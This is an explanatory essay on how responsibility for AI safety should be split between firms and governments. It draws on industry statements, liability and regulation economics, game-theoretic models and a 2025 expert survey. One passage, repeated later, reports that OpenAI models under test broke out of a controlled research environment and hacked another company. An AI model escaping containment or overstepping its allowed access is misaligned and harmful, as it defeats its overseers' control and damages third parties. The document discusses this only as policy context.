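# Does the AI transition to 2030 and beyond require firm-level safety responsibility as well as government regulation?

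## The question and the main answers to it

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence takes over a large share of economic and administrative work. It brings societal-scale risks, such as mass cyberattack, loss of human control over AI systems and large job losses, which mainly harm people other than the responsible company and its customers. Governments can reduce these risks by making and enforcing laws, and companies can reduce them through how they build and use AI. People disagree about how to divide this work, and in particular about firm-level safety responsibility, which means the duties to prevent harm that a company itself carries out, whether voluntarily, by agreement with other companies or because the law requires it.

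Much of the debate looks ahead to about 2030, mostly because of forecasts that put very capable AI a little before then. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further, with a very strong chance of arriving in the next few years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, so his forecast deserves some caution. But some buyers of AI are also planning for 2030. Banner Health, an American group of 33 hospitals, wants to halve its clinicians' administrative tasks by then, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Anthropic is targeting health systems with Claude*.

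Use is growing quickly enough to make the question pressing even if Amodei is wrong. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn relayed in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Revenue is only a rough measure of what the systems do for customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reported in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI agents could perform some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Amodei wrote in his January essay that three years earlier AI could barely write a single line of code.

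### An agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks with tools and little human direction. The agent rebooks appointments and checks clinical documents against an insurer's requirements. Intermountain Health, an American hospital group, already uses agents for both jobs, according to *Health systems scale AI agents* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital in this example is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. A separate company, the developer, trained the underlying model. If that model is among the most capable of its day, the company is a frontier developer.

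The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found. OpenAI, for instance, evaluated the models behind its ChatGPT for Healthcare product with physicians. The developer can also retrain the model, add safeguards or cut off access. But it has no good way of knowing that this hospital's cancellation policy is out of date, or whether a nurse checks the agent's work.

The hospital, by contrast, knows its patients and routines and can decide which tasks to hand over, which software the agent may reach and when a person must approve a step, but it cannot repair a fault in the model itself. AdventHealth, a Florida-based group, ran a trial with about 1,500 staff partly to learn how closely it could monitor OpenAI's business product. It then began testing a version that restricts outside connections and stays off the live internet, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Why hospitals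 are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has so far succeeded with agents in administrative work, where it can tolerate some errors.

A software vendor often stands between the developer and the hospital. Epic, which sells electronic health records, offers a tool that lets hospitals build their own agents and supply them with hospital policies. More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI in some form, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. Since October 2026, those agents have also been able to act inside other companies' applications, according to Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026). An agent's mistake can therefore affect software that neither the hospital nor the developer wrote.

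A regulator, a public body with legal power over companies, usually knows the least about any one agent and depends heavily on what companies report. But it can compel them to report, and it can set binding rules for every hospital and developer at once.

Who should act depends on what goes wrong. If the agent cancels the wrong appointments because the hospital gave it a bad policy, the hospital can fix that the same day. If the model misreads clear instructions, only the developer can make a lasting fix. Some failures involve no deployer, so even a careful hospital could not prevent them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

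### Three meanings of "require"

Does the transition *require* firm-level responsibility? People who seem to disagree about this are sometimes answering different questions.

One practical question is whether law can work at all unless firms do part of the job. The hospital example suggests that it can't, since no inspector can watch every setting on every agent. Lehane takes the same view of developers, writing that laws will not make advanced AI safe without concrete practices inside the laboratories, beginning with monitoring what the models do. This view is a factual claim about how regulation works, so evidence from other industries can support or weaken it.

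Another question is whether firms have a moral duty to keep the public safe, whatever the law says. The heads of six large technology companies signed a statement at the White House on 29 September 2026 saying that they do. It holds every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and commits the signatories to a set of controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

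The remaining question, a legal one, is whether legislators should place safety duties on firms. Someone could answer yes to this and no to the moral question if they think a company owes the public only what the law demands. President Trump took the opposite position in September, when he told reporters that AI companies "have to self-police". He had also pushed back on calls for new safety rules. Answering yes to the practical question does not settle the legal or the moral one. If law depends on what firms do, that may be a reason to compel them, or a reason to doubt that compulsion will achieve much.

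### Chosen, agreed and imposed duties

A duty's source matters because it determines who can cancel it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic chose the delay and can end it. Amodei presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Even a firmer public promise is still voluntary if no law obliges the company to make or keep it.

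The White House accord is a duty agreed among firms. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to control their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies already took or had already promised some of the measures, Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But unlike separate promises, a joint text lets each signatory hold the others to the same words. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the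 accord as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

Competition law is also an obstacle to agreements among competitors. Amodei concedes in a September essay that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI are "legally challenging" and would need government support (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

New AI statutes impose some legal duties. California's SB 53, for example, requires transparency from developers and protects whistleblowers. Much older laws impose duties too. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection and competition agency), argues that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. She adds that several judges have let such cases proceed past their first stage.

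### Profit within the rules

The narrowest view of what firms owe is Milton Friedman's. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If an executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from employees through lower wages. Friedman says the executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, without any authority from voters.

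Friedman adds two objections about consequences. An executive who knows how to make and sell a product has no special knowledge of how to cure inflation or poverty. If an executive tries anyway, the owners may fire them, or customers and staff may leave for less scrupulous rivals.

Applied to AI, the argument rules out less than it seems to, because safety work that pays for itself is ordinary business and safety work that the law requires is part of the rules. The argument applies only to work that costs more than it earns and that no law requires. For that work, the objection from ignorance looks weak, because a developer's executives know more about the faults of their own models than almost anyone else. Owners also sometimes want more than profit, which Friedman allows for, using a hospital as the example. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors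 that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). People who bought shares after that warning can't easily say that management is taxing them.

The point about less scrupulous rivals still holds, and it is the most important one for AI. Friedman's doctrine is also inconsistent about ethical custom. His opening statement includes it among the rules, while his closing one requires only open and free competition without deception or fraud. The two versions could lead to different answers on whether a company may release a model that it believes to be dangerous.

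### A new regulator, or none

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accepts that firms should be careful but opposes creating a new agency to enforce this. In August 2026 he called the idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would have to queue for testing and approval, and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Two months earlier he had estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that every month counted, as Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

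Kahn, a columnist at *Fortune*, replied that restaurants and carmakers compete well under safety rules, that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War with fairly strict controls on nuclear material. These examples show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they don't fully address the narrower worry that a slow approval process could use up a lead measured in months.

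In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission. He argued that they face heavy product liability if a model enables a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish companies whose models behave unpredictably. His argument depends on each company trusting the other to slow down too. Sacks suggests that they agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he dismisses their request for relief from antitrust law as a bid to form a cartel.

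In his January essay, Amodei calls for both voluntary steps by companies and government action that binds everyone. He considers the voluntary steps an easy choice but is somewhat wary of government action, because rules can destroy economic value, backfire or coerce people who may turn out to be right about the risks. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reads Amodei as limiting government's role to market failures such as collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each has an incentive not to.

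Amodei's position became stricter over the year, and by June it included compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In November Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution", and that society needs regulation in addition to liability (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This is because, as with Friedman's unscrupulous rival, a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

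OpenAI has changed its position more. In 2025 it proposed that any federal requirements on AI firms should be entirely voluntary, as Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) noted in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. By September 2026 Lehane was writing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national rules only for the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and wants industry standards to complement those rules without replacing them.

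Khan gives companies' own choices the least weight. To Khan, Meta's experiments in self-governance, which began around 2018, seemed designed mostly to keep government away. Khan wants prosecutors to use existing law against AI executives now, and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest firms. Khan and Sacks both start from the liability companies already face, but Sacks thinks it gives firms enough reason to be careful, while Khan thinks Congress must add to it.

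### Who gains from the rules

When companies ask for regulation of their own industry, critics suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, in which a dominant firm shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Sacks made this accusation in October 2025, in a dispute that seems to have begun with the company's support for SB 53. In Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller argues that regulation would favour large firms because only rich companies can afford independent testing and a ten-person start-up can't staff a compliance department. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that a coordinated slowdown would favour whoever is already ahead.

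Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports exempt small firms. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train models above a very high threshold of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Miller's ten-person start-up would fall well below these thresholds. However, Frazier notes that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds in existing laws spare them the burden. The thresholds also don't help a large challenger that has just crossed them.

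Brennan and colleagues make nearly the opposite charge. They fear that AI companies will back weak rules to head off strong ones. An example would be a federal law that requires a few disclosures and forbids states to require more. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. Technology companies facing calls for a ban supported regulation instead, and Washington state passed a law that Microsoft backed, with optional audits, although campaigners had wanted to stop police use altogether.

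A rule can be good even if its sponsor backs it out of self-interest, and the two charges need to be checked differently. Miller's depends on how much compliance costs a small competitor. The charge from Brennan and colleagues depends on what a law requires of the largest firms beyond what they already did, and on whether it stops states from going further. Amodei agrees with the critics on that last point, at least on paper. He writes in his November essay that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to demand more in most areas.

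## Economic theory on what markets, liability and regulation each leave undone

Sacks and Khan both count on liability, a company's legal duty to pay for harm it causes, but they disagree about how much care it produces. Economists studied that question long before frontier AI existed, starting with what a market does when no law applies. A hospital will pay more for an agent that books the right appointments, so a developer can profit from building one, but the hospital has little reason to pay extra for a model that would be less useful to someone attacking a power grid. The damage from such an attack is an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it.

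The law can make companies take externalities into account through liability, which charges them after the harm, or through regulation, which tells them beforehand what to do. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares the two on four criteria: whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

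### Who knows more, and who can pay

In ordinary accidents, whoever creates a risk usually knows more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability. The owner of a garden, for example, knows better than any official whether a tree threatens the neighbour's garage. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses this mathematically. In the model, the regulator knows how dangerous companies are on average but can't tell them apart, so it sets one standard for all of them. The safest companies then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Under liability, each company can adjust its care to the risk it knows it creates.

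A frontier developer likewise knows more than any official about its own models. But Shavell also considers a risk that depends partly on something only the authority knows, in which case companies may underestimate the danger and regulation can correct them. An intelligence agency would be such an authority if it knew which foreign hackers were trying to steal AI models. The test therefore gives a split result for AI, because governments may know more than developers about some of the people who would misuse the models.

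Liability works less well when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a precaution costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, so its benefit to society would be five times its cost.

Now suppose the developer is worth $5 billion. It can't lose more than that, however large the accident, so its own expected loss falls only from $5 million to $2.5 million. It would spend $10 million to save $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would refuse, even if it knew exactly how dangerous its model was and was certain that victims would sue and win. Counting the customers it would lose after an accident doesn't change the result, because the $5 billion already includes everything the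 company has.

With these numbers, the precaution pays for itself once the company is worth $20 billion. Anthropic is surely worth more than that, so the largest developers would take this precaution. But the problem returns if the accident is larger. If the harm were $10 trillion and the company were worth $1 trillion, halving the same risk would be worth $5 billion a year to society and $500 million a year to the company. The company would turn down any precaution that cost between those two amounts.

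*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear reactors because both could cause more harm than any industry could compensate. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most the industry can insure. This helps victims get money quickly but, as Kierans and colleagues note, does nothing to limit the harm itself. They still see the Act as a model for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and developers would be offered a cap on liability as an incentive to take part.

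Under that bargain, a cap of $1 billion in the accident example would reduce the company's gain from the precaution to $500,000. The company would then have even less reason to choose the precaution, so the certificate would have to require it.

### Escaping suit, and the cost of each system

A company that could pay for all the harm it causes may still expect to escape liability. Shavell's examples are harms that are hard to trace, that appear only after many years, or that are spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI could cause harms of all these kinds. If a hacker uses a model to break into a bank, the police may never identify the hacker, let alone the model. If an AI agent causes the damage, the developer, the software vendor and the deployer can each blame the others. Kierans and colleagues add that many developers disclose too little about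 their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who is liable.

In the accident example, a company worth $100 billion would gain the full $50 million from the precaution if it were certain to be sued successfully. If it thought the chance was below one in five, its gain would fall below $10 million and it would not take the precaution. Courts could in principle correct this by multiplying the damages, so that a company held liable only one time in five would pay five times the harm. This can work for small harms, but a $100 billion accident would lead to a $500 billion bill, which few companies could pay.

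Liability leaves an even larger gap for job losses. Workers generally can't sue a developer just because its product made their jobs unnecessary, even if the developer is rich and the cause is obvious.

Liability usually does best on the test of administrative cost. Courts and lawyers work only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies that would never have caused any. This advantage probably matters little for frontier AI, because there are so few frontier developers. If inspecting one of them cost $20 million a year and led it to adopt the precaution, society would still be $20 million better off.

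### Using both

Shavell's model generally favours using liability and regulation together, so that companies must meet a minimum standard and also pay for the harm they cause. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of liability leads many companies to do more than the minimum.

How far the regulatory minimum can fall depends on how well liability works. In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause harm of anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000, and a regulator working alone would do best to make each spend $86.12 on care. If every company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best minimum falls to $70. With $70,000 and a 65% chance, it is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it is $86.12 again, so liability adds nothing. For AI, this suggests a different mix for different harms. Liability with a light minimum standard might be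 enough for an agent that loses a hospital's bookings, but preventing a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer has to depend mostly on regulation.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give a reason for regulation to replace some liability. Courts make mistakes, so companies can't predict what they will owe, and some will avoid new activities that would benefit society. Safety standards set in advance can reduce this uncertainty if companies that comply face less liability. The argument has some force for AI, since the benefits of a new model may go well beyond its developer's profits. However, if meeting the standard protects a company from being sued, the company has no legal reason to take further precautions, including ones the regulator didn't think of.

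### A precaution the regulator has never heard of

A regulator could solve the accident example by ordering every developer to take the $10 million precaution, regardless of what each developer is worth, but only if it knows the precaution exists. If the precaution is a new way to monitor a model during training, which one developer's engineers thought of last month and have told nobody about, the regulator can't know to require it.

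The regulator can't name this precaution in a rule. It could instead order developers to keep the yearly chance of the accident at or below 1 in 2,000, but it couldn't check whether they had. A developer that skips the precaution has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without the accident, and one that takes it has about a 99.5% chance, so ten years without the accident would be almost no evidence that the developer had complied. The regulator could also order developers to take all reasonable precautions. An inspector would then have to judge whether they had, and a developer would have no reason to mention the one it left out.

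A court has the advantage of hindsight. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court could make the same comparison for an AI developer after an accident, once experts had found out what the engineers knew. By then, the harm has happened and the $5 billion company has no money left to pay damages.

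A regulator could compel AI companies to take safety measures that they have too little reason to take on their own, but it doesn't know which measures to require. The companies do know, so legal scholars have proposed making them write part of the regulation.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed one version, enforced self-regulation, in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes safety rules for its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules, and the agency checks the compliance staff. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. A developer's engineers could therefore put their new monitoring method into a rule that binds their employer.

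The approach depends on the company offering its best ideas, but the company may prefer to write rules it already meets. The agency must also judge a separate set of rules for each company, which would be a huge task in an industry with thousands of firms. This looks manageable with a handful of frontier developers, but officials who negotiate with the same few companies year after year may come to share their views. Compliance staff have a related problem, because they are supposed to report the people who pay their salaries.

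Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), sorted rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. A rule can require an action, such as installing a particular filter, or a result, such as keeping pollution below a limit. Management-based regulation governs the planning that comes before both, by making a company analyse its own risks, write a plan and, in stronger versions, follow it. Coglianese and Lazer thought this most useful where companies differ too much for a single prescription and where the regulator can't easily measure results. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions.

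A duty to plan may produce plans that change little in practice. A regulator that lacks the knowledge to write a good rule may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad plan. The $5 billion developer would still lose money on the precaution, so it has a motive to leave that precaution out of its analysis. Comparing plans is a partial remedy. If another developer's plan includes the precaution, the regulator learns about it and can ask the other developers why they don't use it.

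### Two companies and a pause

The discussion so far has treated each developer as deciding alone, but competition adds another problem. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue training. If one continues while the other pauses, it takes $4 billion of business from its rival. Each training run also creates a danger that costs each company $3 billion in expectation, whichever company carries it out. The table gives each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with both pausing.

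| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +1 |
| A continues | A: +1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or continue. If B pauses, A gains $1 billion by continuing. If B continues, A loses $6 billion by continuing and $7 billion by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and each loses $6 billion, although neither would have lost anything if both had paused. This is a collective action problem, and Anthropic uses the same reasoning to argue for rules that bind all developers.

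A promise to pause doesn't help much here, because each company still gains $1 billion by breaking it. A $2 billion penalty for continuing would change both decisions, provided that someone can detect a secret training run and no third developer is beyond the law's reach. Companies that face this choice repeatedly might keep to a pause without a penalty, if each can see what the other is doing and would resume training as soon as the other did.

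The result would change if each training run cost each company $5 billion instead of $3 billion. A company that continued alone would then lose $1 billion, so pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This is roughly the situation Sacks has in mind when he tells frightened companies to stop. But it requires the company itself to lose the $5 billion. The table excludes harm to the public, and a company can't lose more than it is worth, so a training run could be extremely dangerous for everyone and still look worthwhile to the company.

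### A weak rule for downstream companies

Developers also share safety work with the companies that build on their models, and here a badly placed rule may do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study one developer and one downstream company that adapts its model, for example for use in medicine. The events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, for the downstream company, or for both.
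2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a safety level x.
4. The downstream company raises the safety level from x to y, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue, which increases with its final safety level y.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals y and the cost of safety work is the square of the amount added. If the developer's share of revenue is d, the profits are:

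- Developer: d × y − x²
- Downstream company: (1 − d) × y − (y − x)²

With an equal revenue split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5.

Now the regulator requires a final safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds, and places the duty only on the downstream company. The developer can then stop its own safety work, because the downstream company will still have to reach 0.4. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises. The downstream company now does all the safety work, and its profit falls from about 0.19 to 0.04, which is still better than not taking part. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

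The same formulas give these results for other minimums, all with an equal split:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level x | Final level y | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer 0.25, downstream 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

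Safety rules that apply only to the downstream company backfire only when they are weak, which with an equal split means between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum for the developer prevents this because the developer can no longer cut its own safety work to nothing. A strict rule on the downstream company alone also raises safety, but it leaves that company with no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream minimum will backfire in this kind of game whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also solved nearly 50,000 cases of a version in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Some minimums backfired there too, when they were just below the unregulated level and fell mostly on the downstream company. Setting a minimum for both companies therefore doesn't guarantee that regulation won't backfire, and the developer's minimum has to be high enough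 to matter.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where strict rules on both companies raise the profits of both. The companies could have agreed to do this extra work without a regulator, but once the developer had done its part, the downstream company would have earned more by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation, which is a more innocent explanation than the regulatory capture that Sacks suspects. The model can't show which explanation is true of any real company, and its companies profit from stricter rules only because customers pay for safety.

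### Audits, subsidies and downstream competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a model with one developer and several competing downstream companies, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation, but the developer loses nothing directly.

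The developer moves first and chooses how much safety data, n, to train on. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model, and afterwards decides how much safety training, k, to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's own data suit its work better, so the developer's data count for less, and the total safety level is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. More data mean fewer accidents, but each addition helps less than the one before.

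Because of these diminishing returns, each agency has a target for total safety and makes up any shortfall left by the developer. Suppose the target is 10 and ρ is one half, so the developer's data count as their square root. If the developer uses 36 units, they count as 6, and each agency adds 4.

A rule that requires the agencies to reach a total of 8 changes nothing, because they already reach 10. If the rule requires 12, each agency adds 6 instead of 4 and the developer doesn't cut back. If an audit makes the developer use at least 64 units, which count as 8, each agency adds only 2 and the total stays at 10. The audit moves work to the developer without making the product safer, but this can still be worthwhile because the developer does the work once for all its customers. To raise the total, the audit would have to require more than 100 units.

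Subsidies work in a similar way. While the agencies are still adding their own training, paying part of their costs raises their target and therefore the total amount of training. Paying part of the developer's costs mostly shifts training from the agencies to the developer, and it raises the total only if the agencies have stopped adding any. Subsidies cost public money but protect profits. Strict rules and fines reduce profits, and if they go too far, the agencies may give up the technology or the developer may leave the market.

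Tsoy also finds that competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense. The developer may do too little, since it pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit in bargaining. The agencies would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more, but they don't because each bargains separately.

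In an extension of the model, if the law moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and the level of safety stays the same. This result depends on the companies being able to pay the damages and to bargain over safety as well as price, so it wouldn't hold for the $5 billion developer and the $100 billion accident.

### Why the two models disagree

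The models reach different results on weak downstream rules mainly because they differ in how the downstream company responds when the developer does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each safety improvement earns the same revenue as the last but costs steadily more to make. The downstream company therefore adds a fixed amount of safety, 0.25 in the example, however much the developer has provided. It makes up for a cut by the developer only if a legal minimum requires it to, which gives the developer an incentive to do less. In Tsoy's model, the agencies fill the gap even without a minimum, so a weak one gives the developer no new incentive to cut.

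The developer's incentive to make its model safe also depends on when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, they agree how to split revenue before the developer does its safety work, so the developer keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's paper, they bargain afterwards, so a less safe model earns the developer a lower fee. A hospital that signs a long contract before the next model exists is closer to the first case, and one that buys a finished model at today's price is closer to the second.

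A legislator can't use either model to judge whether a particular law is too weak, because a safety level of 0.4 doesn't correspond to anything an inspector could measure. In both models, the regulator can see each company's safety level and enforce the minimum perfectly, so the problem of the unknown precaution doesn't arise. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and concentrates on smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

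Another reason to be careful about applying either model to the worst accidents is that in both, downstream companies can make up for safety work the developer didn't do. A hospital can do this to some extent by having a nurse check what the agent does. But no downstream company can make up for a failure during the developer's own tests, such as the OpenAI breakout.

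## Expert surveys and crisis exercises on whose job each risk is

Formal models can show how a duty on one company changes what another company does, but they can't show which risks are serious or who is able to reduce them. Most of the harms haven't happened yet, so there is little data on either question. Researchers have instead surveyed specialists and run simulated crises with officials.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from biased decisions to new weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the rest, and reading others' reasons can resolve disagreements caused only by misreading a question. The three rounds ran from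 September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The questions covered the five years to September 2030.

### How likely the panel thought a catastrophe was

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable that is harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy.

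The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With mitigations, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table gives the averages for four of the risks that the panel rated most severe.

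| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

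The large fall for competitive races fits the idea that developers would be more careful if they could count on their rivals to be careful too. But a risk that starts high also has further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations. They also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have pictured strict laws while another pictured better testing inside companies. Because the scenario combines company and government efforts, the survey can't show how much improvement the panel expected from each.

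These percentages are averages of beliefs, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. They also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. A $100 billion loss is far easier to imagine than a million deaths, and the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. One panellist asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The two readings could give very different numbers for fraud or cybercrime, which existed before AI.

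The panel may also have leaned towards worry. Only 163 of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Other experts volunteered, and people who fear AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record did. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but at least one used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group is right.

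The risks aren't independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding them up. For example, a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count as a dangerous capability, a cyberattack and a result of competitive pressure. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for risks that overlap. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study shows experts think these risks deserve attention now, not that they will definitely happen.

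The numbers are probably more useful for comparing risks than for predicting any of them. Even the comparison is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, about 15% to 27%, overlaps the intervals for the other four risks in the panel's top five.

### Who should act, and who would suffer

The experts also rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Responsibility here had three parts:

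- obligation, meaning how far the group should take the lead
- capability, meaning whether it has the skills and resources
- causal influence, meaning how much it contributes to the harm

Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which were grouped together in the study. Deployers were rated moderately to highly responsible for many risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI but don't necessarily use it received a 2 or 3.

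The pattern for vulnerability was almost the reverse. The panel scored users and the affected public at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers scored 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. Companies that supply computing power and data scored about 2. So the panel mostly doesn't expect the people with the most to lose to be the ones who prevent the harm.

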